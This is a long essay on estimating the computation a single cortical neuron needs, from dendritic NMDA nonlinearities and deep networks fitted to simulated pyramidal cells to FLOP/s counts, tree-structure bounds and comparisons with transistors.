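Here D stands for the synapses and dendrites, which turn incoming spikes into a current, and G stands for the spike generator, which the Hodgkin-Huxley model describes. The split is approximate, because spikes also travel back into the dendrites and affect how later inputs combine.

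The reductions by Kistler, Izhikevich and others show that a spike generator (G) that needs little computation works nearly as well as a detailed one. But a neuron's total computation also includes the dendritic stage (D), which could still need a lot. If the dendrites took a million operations per millisecond, dropping the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 1,200 would save about 0.1% of the total. The reply is therefore right that neurons don't necessarily need little computation, even if the Hodgkin-Huxley detail is dispensable.

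This reply doesn't establish that neurons require a lot of computation. People who expect large requirements would still have to show that no system using little computation reproduces the map as accurately as the brain's tasks require. They would also have to show that the map's complexity is useful to the brain, which is a separate question. And if only the map matters, one can't assume a neuron needs a million FLOP/s just because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take that much.

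### How dendrites combine their inputs

The location of inputs matters in a real neuron, unlike in a point neuron. A dendrite is a thin, leaky cable, so the voltage change from a synapse is largest near the synapse, then shrinks and spreads out in time on its way to the cell body. Two synapses on the same short stretch of dendrite share a local voltage, while two on distant branches may hardly affect each other.

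Dendrites can also amplify their inputs, and much of this depends on NMDA receptors. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which opens two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open and close within a few milliseconds, whatever the voltage. NMDA receptors also need the membrane to be depolarised, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks the channel. In a standard model, the unblocked fraction is

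```
B(V) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γV) [Mg] / 3.57)
```

where V is the local membrane voltage in millivolts, [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in mM, and γ sets how steeply the block lifts. With γ = 0.08 per mV and 1 mM of magnesium, B is 1.3% at −70 mV, 13% at −40 mV and 42% at −20 mV. The current also depends on how far the voltage is from the receptor's equilibrium potential, which is near 0 mV. That distance falls from 70 to 40 mV as the dendrite depolarises from −70 to −40 mV, but the current still grows more than fivefold.

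The extra current depolarises the dendrite further and unblocks more receptors. The same kind of positive feedback occurs in the sodium channels of the squid axon, but here it involves only synapses that have recently received glutamate. It can produce an NMDA spike, a large local voltage change that may never leave its branch as a spike. The effect of one input therefore depends on which of its neighbours have also been active. NMDA receptors are also slow. In the simulations described below, their conductance decays with a time constant of 70 ms, compared with 3 ms for AMPA receptors, so a branch stays sensitive to inputs from tens of milliseconds earlier.

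Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, show how sharp the transition can be. In a simulated human cell, they activated more and more synapses at once on one branch. Up to about 35 synapses, each addition raised the voltage at the cell body by less than the one before. Beyond that, the voltage rose steeply. When they gave the synapses on the same branch rat properties, the response was roughly linear for fewer than 50 synapses.

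Other dendritic mechanisms can compute functions that would otherwise take a small network. The 2023 review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes some human cortical cells whose dendritic calcium spikes are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when it is stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together (exclusive-or), which no single threshold unit can do.

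The 1952 model has none of these mechanisms. But multi-compartment models use gating equations like its own throughout the dendrites, so a further question is how much those equations contribute to the whole cell's complexity.

### Measuring the complexity of a map

The usual method is to simulate a detailed neuron, record its inputs and outputs, and look for the smallest artificial network that can predict the outputs from the inputs. A map that needs a larger network is more complex, at least for that family of networks.

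Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel published an early version in 2003. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, predicting the output of their pyramidal cell required at least two layers of sigmoid units. The hidden units represented nonlinear dendritic branches, and the output unit represented the threshold at the cell body. Early fits like this one predicted time-averaged firing rates, not the times of individual spikes.

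A two-layer cell need not take much more computation than a point neuron. If each synapse belongs to only one branch, the two have the same number of synaptic weights for the same inputs. A two-layer cell with 10,000 synapses on 50 branches needs 50 extra nonlinear functions and 50 extra weights, which adds only a few per cent to the computation even if each function takes ten operations.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, set the stricter target of predicting every spike to the millisecond. They first posted the paper in 2019, and *Neuron* published it in 2021. Their main measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking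 scores 1.

High AUC values can be misleading because spikes are rare. The simulated cell fired about once per second, so there were about 999 silent milliseconds for every one with a spike. An AUC of 0.991 means that, on average, about nine of those 999 get a higher score than the millisecond with the spike. Some of those nine may be right next to the spike, though. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a prediction with every spike 1 ms late would count as entirely wrong at this resolution, even though it would be quite good for most purposes.

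Beniaguev and colleagues began with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 inputs. A network with one hidden unit, given the last 80 ms of input, predicted the neuron's spikes with an AUC of 0.997. The network's learned weights decayed exponentially with the age of the input, and the researchers could recover the neuron's time constant from them. The method therefore finds a simple map when the neuron is simple.

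### The layer 5 cell

The main target was a model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, which Segev had published with Etay Hay and other colleagues in 2011. The model had 639 dendritic compartments and 12 types of ion channel. Each compartment had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. Some received spikes at high rates to represent the many synapses on a real stretch of dendrite. At most, the cell's total input equaled that from 8,000 excitatory synapses each firing once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each firing four times per second.

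Beniaguev and colleagues tried many ordinary fully connected networks, and none fit well. A temporal convolutional network, in which each layer applies the same filters at every moment to a window of recent activity, did. With seven layers and 128 channels per layer, it reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage between spikes.

They then removed the NMDA receptors and left only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913 on this cell, while a network of the same size had reached only 0.9769 on the full cell. The NMDA receptors therefore created most of the need for depth. A network with just four hidden units was enough for a single branch with nine NMDA synapses (in a model of a different cell), so the need for depth seems to come from combining many such branches.

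This supports both sides of the dispute. The cell without NMDA receptors still had its sodium, potassium and calcium channels, with their gating variables, and a network with one hidden layer was enough to predict its output. That result fits well with Christiano's suspicion about gating detail. But the full cell was much harder to predict, so we can't infer from the gating result that the whole input-output map is simple.

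The comparison is imperfect because Beniaguev and colleagues had to raise the input rates to make up for the lost current. The gating also has some effect. A single hidden unit was enough to predict the integrate-and-fire neuron, but not the cell without NMDA receptors. A four-layer network predicted that cell better than a one-layer network did, with an AUC of 0.996, and removing one type of potassium channel from the cell body made prediction even easier.

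### From network size to FLOP/s

Carlsmith estimates that deep networks fitted to single neurons, including this one and two fitted to cells in the retina, take between about 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. The layer 5 network is at the top of this range. It has around 10 million weights. If the simulation stores the results for earlier moments, it uses each weight once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition:

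```
10,000,000 weights × 2 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s
```

This is about 20,000 times Carlsmith's figure for the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model. But the detailed simulation takes far more computation, since Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation.

Most of these weights have little to do with depth. The first layer has a separate weight for every input, every channel and every past millisecond it covers, which comes to 1,278 × 128, or about 164,000 weights per millisecond. A later layer has only 128 × 128, or about 16,000 per millisecond. The network with one hidden layer that scored 0.9769 covered 43 ms, so it had about 7 million weights and took roughly 70% as much computation as the network with seven layers. Similarly, the result without NMDA receptors shows that a shallower network was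 enough, but it doesn't show that the network took much less computation.

The integrate-and-fire test shows that this kind of count can be badly misleading. With 100 inputs and an 80 ms window, the fitted network has 8,000 weights and takes 16,000 operations per millisecond, while simulating the neuron directly takes about five. Most of the difference comes from multiplications by zero, because only about 26 input spikes fall within the window at any moment. Skipping them would cut the fitted network to a few dozen operations per millisecond. This would save less in the layer 5 network, because only its first layer receives spikes directly.

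### Smaller networks on the same data

Beniaguev and colleagues released their data so that others could look for more compact models. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one that was about a thousand times smaller. Their idea was to replace the long window of past inputs with a set of internal variables that decay slowly:

```
s(t) = exp(−Δt/τs) s(t−1) + w x(t)
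c(t) = f(s(t), m(t−1))
m(t) = exp(−Δt/τm) m(t−1) + λ (1 − exp(−Δt/τm)) c(t)
```

Here x(t) contains the input spikes, w contains the synaptic weights, and s(t) holds a fading trace of each input. The vector m(t) contains the model's memory units, each with its own time constant τm. The function f is a small artificial network with one hidden layer. It computes how the inputs and the current memory change each memory unit, and λ sets how large those changes can be. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the prediction. Because the memory units retain information about past inputs, the model doesn't need separate weights for every past millisecond.

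An Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron with 20 memory units and about 53,000 parameters exceeded an AUC of 0.991. Spieler and colleagues then built a version, the Branch-ELM, that adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before passing the sums to f. It exceeded 0.991 with 8,104 parameters, and a smaller Branch-ELM reached 0.9915 with 5,329.

The table compares the fits. The last two columns are calculated from the others, with two operations per parameter per millisecond and 999 silent milliseconds per spike.

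| Model fitted to the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC | Silent milliseconds ranked above a spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 88 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| One hidden layer, 43 ms window | about 7 million | 0.977 | 23 | 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Convolutional network, seven layers | about 10 million | 0.991 | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Long short-term memory network | 266,000 | 0.991 | 9 | 5 × 10⁸ |
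| ELM | 53,000 | 0.991 | 9 | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Branch-ELM, smallest version | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 8 | 1 × 10⁷ |

Integrate-and-fire units predict spikes well when an experimenter injects current at the cell body, but this one did poorly when it had to combine inputs from across the dendrites. Adding adaptation didn't help. Spieler and colleagues suspect that both fitted models stayed below their spiking threshold, so better training might improve them somewhat. They also tried an ELM with one memory unit, a plain weighted sum of its inputs and no reset. It reached only 0.926.

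So the reply is right that the whole cell does more than its spike generator. The extra complexity seems to be of a different kind, though. The model needed between 10 and 20 memory units, compared with two variables in the best simple spiking models, and it did significantly worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer from f. But time constants of about 25 ms, typical of a neuron's membrane, were enough for all the memory units, and none had to represent a particular ion channel.

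The price of that complexity depends on how one counts the inputs. If the simulation updates every input every millisecond, the smallest Branch-ELM takes only about four times as much computation as the integrate-and-fire unit, because the inputs dominate both. If the simulation handles inputs only when spikes arrive, the gap is wider. The input traces all decay at the same rate, so one running total per branch is enough. The smallest version has 45 branches, 15 memory units and 30 hidden units, and its internal network takes

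```
2 × [(45 + 15) × 30 + 30 × 15] = 4,500 operations per millisecond
```

An integrate-and-fire unit that receives ten spikes per millisecond takes about 15 floating-point operations per millisecond. By this count, the dendrites multiply the computation by 300, which would matter a great deal to anyone who had planned for integrate-and-fire units. The total is still only 4.5 million FLOP/s, slightly less than four single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models take by Izhikevich's count.

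Part of the saving came from knowing the cell's anatomy. Neighbouring inputs in the data usually belonged to the same dendritic branch, and the Branch-ELM did worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored this order. Using the anatomy is legitimate when designing a replacement for a known cell that needs less computation, but the count of 5,329 parameters leaves out some information that the modeller supplied.

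Spieler and colleagues also tested the ELM on tasks other than imitating a neuron. In one, the model received two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and had to output their sum. A single ELM neuron outperformed a long short-term memory network with five times as many parameters, while a network of integrate-and-fire units did poorly. In another task, Pathfinder-X, the model received an image one pixel at a time and had to determine whether a path connected two dots. A single ELM neuron with about 100,000 parameters scored 77%, while a standard transformer did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Specialised sequence models scored higher, up to 98%.

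For these tasks the ELM neuron needed 100 to 150 memory units, many more than it needed to imitate the layer 5 cell, so the results don't show that a biological neuron could do the same. But they suggest that slowly decaying memory and combining inputs nonlinearly can be useful in a building block. The ELM neuron does both without any Hodgkin-Huxley equations, so the results are close to what Christiano would have predicted.

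### How much accuracy to demand

A fitted model can be much simpler if it has less to predict. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, who modelled a pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 with inputs similar to those in a living animal. They predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy using a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a single nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree, which is hardly more complicated than a standard artificial unit.

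This doesn't contradict the layer 5 results, because the cell, the inputs and the target all differed. As Aizenbud and colleagues note, Ujfalussy's team considered only the voltage below the spiking threshold. A model can predict the voltage accurately most of the time and still miss the moments when the voltage crosses the threshold.

The required accuracy is also unknown. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists still disagree about when the exact times of spikes matter and when their average rate is enough. He guesses that rates are enough in many contexts, but not all. If he's right, the AUC at 1 ms precision measures a lot of detail that the brain doesn't use, and a much smaller network might preserve everything that matters.

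One could instead require a model's errors to be no larger than the variation in a real neuron's responses to repeats of the same stimulus. But some of that variation may come from inputs the experimenter can't see, and so may not be noise. Even a model with high scores may not capture enough of what the neuron does. Carlsmith compares such models to a system that predicts the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of human speech but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

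### Human and rat neurons

More recent work compares cells by keeping the network fixed and measuring how well it does. Aizenbud and colleagues built models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, with three of each from layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. For each cell they trained a convolutional network with three layers and 128 units per layer, and converted its AUC into a "functional complexity index" (FCI):

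```
FCI = log10(1000 (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 (1 − 0.9))
```

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. They adjusted each cell's input to make the cell fire about once per second, so that differences in firing rate wouldn't distort the comparison.

The human cells averaged 0.38 on the index and the rat cells 0.22. These values correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network made roughly twice as many ranking errors on the human cells. The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index and explained 74% of its variance. Human synapses also raised the index, because their NMDA receptors have a larger conductance and respond more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all the cells rat synapses, the human cells were still more complex on average, but by less. Changing only the steepness or only the other synaptic properties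 raised the index slightly, while changing both raised it much more.

They posted these results in 2024. A version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, according to *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the team shares its trained networks. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues report that networks of every depth tested were less accurate on human layer 2/3 cells than on rat ones. A different measure also suggests that the human cells are more complex. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), Guy Eyal and colleagues proposed counting how many NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without their affecting one another. The count is about 25 in human layer 2/3 cells and 14 in rat cells, according to Shapira and colleagues' review.

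The difference between the species seems real within these models, but we can learn little from it about FLOP/s. The index is a logarithmic measure of one network's errors, so a cell with an index of 0.38 doesn't take 1.7 times as much computation as one with 0.22. For the average cell of either species, a three-layer network also passed the 0.991 mark that had required seven layers in the earlier study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Aizenbud and colleagues used different inputs and put voltage-gated channels only in the cell body and axon. Since the dendrites had no such channels, the complexity they measured can't come from Hodgkin-Huxley-style gating there.

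Size may explain part of the gap. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, gives an average total dendritic length of 11.6 mm for human layer 2/3 cells and 5.5 mm for rodent ones. Aizenbud and colleagues placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so longer dendrites also had more inputs. An estimate that assigns computation to each synapse already includes some of that difference.

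Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), the press release for the published study, suggests that the study could inspire AI systems built from more powerful units. But a unit that is harder to predict isn't necessarily a better building block. Testing whether it is better requires giving it a task, as the 2026 preprint *What can a neuron compute* does with simulated cortical cells.

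### What the smallest network can and can't prove

A network that reproduces a map shows that the map takes no more computation than that network, but a smaller network might reproduce it too. Beniaguev and colleagues described their measure as an upper bound and noted that they had tried only two families of networks. The ELM neuron showed how loose the bound was by cutting the number of parameters from about 10 million to about 5,000 without losing accuracy.

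Anyone who uses the reply to defend large computational requirements needs a lower bound, meaning a proof or at least good evidence that much less computation would not be enough. Failed searches provide some evidence. Many fully connected networks could not fit the layer 5 cell, and the ELM neuron got worse with fewer than about 10 memory units. But each failure applies to one kind of network and one training method. Before the ELM neuron existed, the failure of smaller convolutional networks might have looked like evidence that millions of weights were necessary.

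The bound also holds only for the inputs in the data. Beniaguev and colleagues used random spikes spread over the whole dendritic tree. According to Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, many dendritic nonlinearities have a stronger effect when inputs arrive close together in both time and place, and there is evidence that real inputs sometimes do. Random inputs may rarely trigger these effects, so a network trained on them could be accurate on random inputs and still fail on a living cell's inputs. But the inputs in a living brain may be much more regular than random ones, and a network that only had to handle those regular inputs could be smaller.

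Finally, all of these networks imitate simulations, not living cells, so any error in the simulation becomes part of the target. A missing mechanism makes the map look too simple. For example, the layer 5 simulation has fixed synaptic strengths, so the fits leave out whatever learning adds to the map. A quirk of the equations, or precision that noise would blur in a real cell, can make the map look too complicated, because the network has to reproduce it to score well. Such errors are likely, because published models of this cell type have failed simple tests outside the problems their makers designed them for.

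Researchers can't yet check the result directly. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed neuron models, told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way to measure a neuron's response to a specific pattern of synaptic inputs in space and time. Experimenters can release glutamate at chosen points on a dendrite in a brain slice, including several points in sequence, but they can't control thousands of synapses at once.

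## Whether a complex neuron does complex work

Even if better experiments confirmed that a cortical neuron is as hard to predict as the simulations suggest, people who expect large compute requirements would still have to show that the complexity behind this difficulty helps the brain perform its tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict but which nobody can use to do a supercomputer's other work.

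Two quantities are easy to confuse here:

```
P = least computation that reproduces the neuron's output spikes
U = least computation per neuron that preserves the brain's performance
```

A model that reproduces every spike also preserves performance, so U can't be larger than P. The networks fitted to the layer 5 cell put an upper limit on P, and therefore on U. But U could be far smaller than P, so a proof that P is large wouldn't show whether U is large.

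In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), Druckmann, a neuroscientist, doubts that small networks can capture what a real neuron does. Yet he would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence contained much biophysical detail. He expects them to look more like giant networks of simple units than giant networks of Hodgkin-Huxley models. He thinks other methods can produce the same kinds of nonlinearity with less computation. To defend the detail, he says, one would have to argue that the brain's methods are much more efficient, and neuroscientists are very far from being able to test that.

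Some evidence suggests that activity in dendrites matters. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Jason Moore and colleagues, who recorded from the dendrites of living animals. The dendrites spiked five times as often as the cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Moore's team thought these spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. Energy is scarce, so the spikes are probably important for something.

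A complex neuron may still compute something simple. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large models of the brain, told Carlsmith about arguments that some active mechanisms in dendrites make the cell behave more like a plain adder. An input from a distant synapse fades on its way to the cell body, and voltage-gated channels can boost it to compensate. Those channels would make the dendrite harder to simulate but simplify the neuron's overall input-output map.

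### Teaching one neuron to read digits

As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a layer 5 pyramidal neuron to do something their seven-layer network could do, such as classify handwritten digits. They suggested using the fitted network to teach the cell. Presumably this would mean using gradient descent through the network to calculate how each synapse should change, then making those changes in the neuron. Carlsmith thought success at tasks believed to need very large networks would be very strong evidence against simple neuron models. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits.

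The result would depend on how hard the task was. A neuron has one output, so the natural task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a 3. If all ten digits are equally common, a cell that never fires is right 90% of the time, and a plain threshold unit does better than that. To show that its dendrites help, the neuron would have to beat the threshold unit by a clear margin on images it hadn't seen during training.

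Memorising patterns has a similar baseline. A threshold unit with N adjustable weights can learn to sort about 2N random patterns into two arbitrary classes. With 10,000 weights, that is about 20,000 patterns. A neuron with 10,000 synapses could therefore learn thousands of patterns using only a weighted sum and a threshold.

A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the cell might be able to compute the function but have no learning rule that finds the right synaptic strengths. Beniaguev's approach avoids this problem by using the fitted network to find them, but it requires control over thousands of synapses, which experimenters don't have in a living cell.

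Simulation is easier, and simulated neurons have learned tasks. Deistler and colleagues trained a two-dendrite cell to respond to unequal inputs and ignore equal ones, but two ReLUs and a threshold unit can do the same. A single ELM neuron learned to add spoken digits, but it had many more memory units than an ELM neuron needs to imitate a cortical cell. Neither result shows that a biological neuron does work that would otherwise take a large network.

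### What a branching tree allows

Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. He suggested that many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up some of the inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs.

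Wherever two branches of a neuron meet, two signals become one. A neuron with 1,000 inputs starts with 1,000 signals and ends with one at the cell body, so it has at most 999 junctions. Between two junctions there is only one signal, so a single function can replace any series of nonlinear functions that act on it there.

Carlsmith compares two neuron models, each with 1,000 inputs. He allows one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function, which is generous, since a ReLU takes less than one. In the first model, a point neuron, the cell body adds all the inputs and applies one nonlinear function. In the second, ten dendritic subunits each do this for 100 inputs, and the cell body then adds their ten outputs and applies a final nonlinear function.

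```
Point neuron:   1,000 + 10                       = 1,010 FLOP
Ten subunits:   10 × (100 + 10) + (10 + 10)      = 1,120 FLOP
```

Each subunit adds 11 operations, ten for its own function and one to sum its output at the cell body. The tree can have at most about 1,000 subunits, so dendrites can add about 11,000 operations. That is roughly 11 times the point neuron's total, which is Carlsmith's cap.

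The tree needs fewer operations because each synapse feeds only one branch. If each of the ten subunits received all 1,000 inputs, as the hidden units of a fully connected network do, the total would be 10 × (1,000 + 10) + 20 = 10,120 operations. The seven-layer network fitted to the layer 5 cell does not use the tree's wiring, but the much smaller Branch-ELM does.

Amodei assumed that each nonlinear function takes little computation and that the tree of sums describes the dendrites well. Druckmann wasn't convinced, and called small multi-layer models a guess about what it takes to capture a neuron's response to realistic inputs. The fitted network already needed seven layers once NMDA receptors were included, and other features of the cell might require many more. He said that ten layers might be manageable but 500 would be difficult, and that nobody knows how many are needed.

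Adding layers wouldn't by itself break the cap, because a tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 999 junctions, however many layers they form. The cap fails if no easily computed function of a branch's current inputs can describe what the branch does. The slowness of NMDA receptors is one reason to think this happens. Spikes that travel back from the cell body are another, since they let one branch affect the rest, although they still pass through the same junctions. Druckmann also mentioned calcium, which moves around inside real neurons and affects some ion channels. Most biophysical models treat calcium very crudely, so even a perfect fit to one of them could miss something that real neurons do.

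### The cost of updating every branch

The cap of 11 also depends on counting one operation for each of the 1,000 inputs at every time step, a large fixed total that makes the subunits' operations look few by comparison. Carlsmith's own estimates count operations only for spikes that arrive. At one spike per input per second, each 1 ms step needs about one addition instead of 1,000.

The table gives the operations per step for both ways of counting. In the right-hand column, the simulation still updates every subunit at every step.

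| Dendritic subunits | Every input added | Only arriving spikes added |
|---|---|---|
| none (point neuron) | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 |

A neuron with 100 subunits takes about 100 times as much computation as the point neuron, and one with 1,000 takes about 1,000 times as much. Carlsmith warns of increases of this size. If the dendrites took 1,111 operations per millisecond, they alone would need nearly as much computation as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, so using a simpler spike generator would save only about half of the total.

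This may be avoidable. With 100 subunits of ten inputs each, a subunit receives a spike only about once every 100 ms. If its output fades predictably after a spike, the simulation need not update it until the next one. Each step then takes 22 operations: one addition, 11 for the single subunit that received a spike, and ten for the cell body. Christiano similarly expected that one could handle firing decisions by collecting inputs over several time steps and then calculating which spikes the neuron would have fired in that period.

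This may not work in a real neuron, because the current through an NMDA receptor changes with the local voltage. Activity elsewhere in the cell can alter that voltage, so a branch that hasn't received a spike may still need an update. The amount of computation also depends on the number of subunits. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, recalled estimates by Bartlett Mel that about five would be enough. Five subunits would take only 66 operations per step, even with constant updates. The tree argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that dendrites need the 20 million operations per millisecond of the seven-layer network, but they could still need anywhere from twice to hundreds of times the computation of a point neuron.

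### Few bits in, fewer out

If neurons send and receive little information, perhaps they can't do much with it. Christiano suggested a rough way to count the bits. A spike that can arrive in any of 1,000 millisecond bins carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, therefore takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Carlsmith supposes it might send out about 10 bits per second.

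These figures limit the computation only very loosely. A table can replace any function of n bits by listing the answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a table for 10 bits has 1,024 entries. But even if the neuron's decision depended only on the last 20 ms of input, the lower rate would give 200 bits, and the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries.

The RSA-240 example showed that a small input can require a lot of work, since factoring a number of only 800 bits can take centuries of processor time. A small output can too. Markus Meister, another retina researcher, told Carlsmith that people produce about 10 to 40 bits per second in various kinds of movement. If a low output rate meant simple work, the whole human brain would be doing simple work.

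The argument must also assume that the functions neurons compute are nothing like factoring. Unreliable synapses provide some support for this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), De Schutter says that only about 20% of spikes trigger neurotransmitter release at synapses in the central nervous system. Changing one digit of a number usually changes its factors completely, so a cell that randomly loses most of its input couldn't factor numbers. The brain can make a connection more reliable by adding release sites, but each one takes up space and uses energy.

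However, a function can tolerate errors in its inputs and still be hard to compute. People recognise a face in a grainy photograph even if many of the pixels are wrong, and programming a computer to do the same took decades. Unreliable inputs rule out functions that depend on every bit, but many other functions that take a lot of computation remain possible.

### Noise and evolution

Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that noise might limit the brain's computing power. He didn't know how to calculate such a limit and didn't try. Noise more clearly limits the precision of each operation. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Christof Koch that variables such as a neuron's voltage have a resolution of 6 to 7 bits, while a standard FLOP uses 32. A model could therefore use less precise arithmetic, but it might need as many operations.

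Noise also affects how accurately a model should predict spikes. In a 2007 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains constantly experience disturbances of that size and keep working. If they react as the simulation did, they can't depend on the exact pattern of spikes, and a model that misses some spikes may lose nothing important. De Schutter, however, said it remains an open question whether the brain manipulates randomness in computationally complex ways.

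A physicist and a neuroscientist both gave Carlsmith an evolutionary reason to doubt that single neurons perform extremely complex computations. The neurons of early animals probably did very simple things, such as trigger a movement in response to a stimulus. Evolution tends to adjust and recombine existing parts, and human neurons don't look very different from those of simple organisms.

De Schutter replied that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying. If every protein, channel or cell had a unique function, a single harmful mutation could make the whole system fail. When functions overlap, another part can take over with only some loss of performance. He believes that neuroscientists often assign one function to a part and never ask whether it has others.

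This explains why neurons are complicated, but it gives little reason to think they compute complicated things. Backup parts make a cell harder to simulate but leave its normal function unchanged, so an engineer whose hardware doesn't mutate could leave many of them out. De Schutter's point about multiple functions is a stronger objection to simplifying, because a channel that looks like a backup in one situation may have its own function in another. He thinks it is dangerous to simplify before understanding the mechanisms, though he also thinks people could probably build AI systems that have very little to do with how the brain works.

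### A locust neuron that multiplies

We can compare a neuron's biophysics with its function only if we know that function. Locusts have one such neuron, the lobula giant movement detector, in each half of the visual system. It responds strongly to objects on a collision course and helps trigger the locust's escape.

Suppose that an object with half-width l approaches the eye at a constant speed v. When the time left before the collision is τ, the object is at a distance vτ, and its angular size is

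```
θ = 2 arctan(l / (vτ))
```

The angle grows slowly at first and then very fast. The neuron's firing rate gradually rises to a peak and then drops quickly. *Emergence of Multiplication in a Biophysical Model of a Wide-Field Visual Neuron* describes a formula for this response, which multiplies the speed at which the image expands by a decaying exponential of its size. With a constant α for the strength of the decay, it is

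```
firing rate ∝ (dθ/dt) · exp(−αθ)
```

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero shows that the peak comes when τ = αl/v. Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

```
θ at the peak = 2 arctan(1/α)
```

The object's size and speed cancel out, so the firing rate peaks when the object reaches a fixed angular size. If α is 4, for example, that size is about 28°. An object 10 cm wide that approaches at 2 metres per second reaches it 100 ms before the collision, and one twice as wide reaches it 200 ms before.

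A cell has no obvious way to multiply two numbers, but it can add and subtract currents. The product above equals exp(log(dθ/dt) − αθ), so the neuron could compute it by subtracting a signal for size from the logarithm of a signal for speed, then taking the exponential. Wang, Dewell and colleagues (2018) identified inhibitory neurons that may supply the size signal. These neurons' firing rate encodes the angular size of an expanding object, and they help to end the detector's firing, which is necessary for the escape behaviour.

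According to Carlsmith, researchers think the biophysics of the detector's dendrites and cell body carries out operations of this kind, and a model could do the same arithmetic directly. Given θ and its rate of change, the formula takes about 12 operations if an exponential counts as ten. One step of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes 120, and a multi-compartment model of the cell would take far more.

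The comparison makes the formula look like a somewhat better substitute for the neuron than it is. The neuron doesn't receive θ or its rate of change directly, so anyone replacing it would have to calculate them from signals that arrive from across the eye. The detector's own dendrites may do some of that calculation. The formula also describes a single object on a collision course, so the neuron may do more in a cluttered scene.

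It is also risky to generalise from the neurons that researchers understand, since they may understand them because those neurons do simple work. Carlsmith acknowledges this, but he thinks it is also plausible that neurons near the senses and muscles are easier to understand because experimenters can easily identify and control their inputs and outputs. These neurons could then be no simpler than those deep in the cortex. Druckmann gave an example where special biophysics is known to matter, the calyx of Held, a synapse in the auditory system that allows very precise timing. He didn't know how typical such cases are.

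### Neurons and transistors

To put numbers on the comparison between neurons and transistors, Carlsmith imagines someone trying to estimate the computing power of an Nvidia V100 chip from its parts, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip can actually perform.

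Michael Steil and collaborators simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about 1 MHz. The simulation ran at 1 kHz on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 GHz, which Carlsmith counts as a slowdown by a factor of about a million. The simulation treated each transistor as a simple component, and modelling the physics inside the transistors would have taken much more computation.

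In an online exchange about brain emulation, one participant compared neurons to transistors. An accurate model of a transistor needs dozens of obscure parameters, but anyone who only wants to know what a digital chip will calculate can treat the transistor as a switch, even though the switch model gets the effects of temperature completely wrong. On this view, a neuron's contribution to the brain's algorithm may be a tiny part of what the cell does, and one can't find that part by studying the neuron alone. It also makes no sense to call a neuron model 90% accurate without saying what it is meant to capture.

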